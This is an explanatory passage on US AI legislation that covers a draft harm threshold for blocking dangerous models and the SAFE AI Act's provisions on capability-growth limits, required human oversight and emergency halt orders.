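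People disagree about how dangerous a model must be before the government can block it. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would set the threshold at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. A fixed threshold gives developers more certainty, but officials would have to predict a model's damage before it was in wide use.

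The SAFE AI Act also does more than the other bills to address the race between developers. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These limits would address the risk that remains after a company has run every required test. A developer that fears a careless rival would also know that its American rivals had to slow down.

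However, the limits would come late. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start. Any bill the present Congress has not passed when it ends in early January 2027 will also lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.
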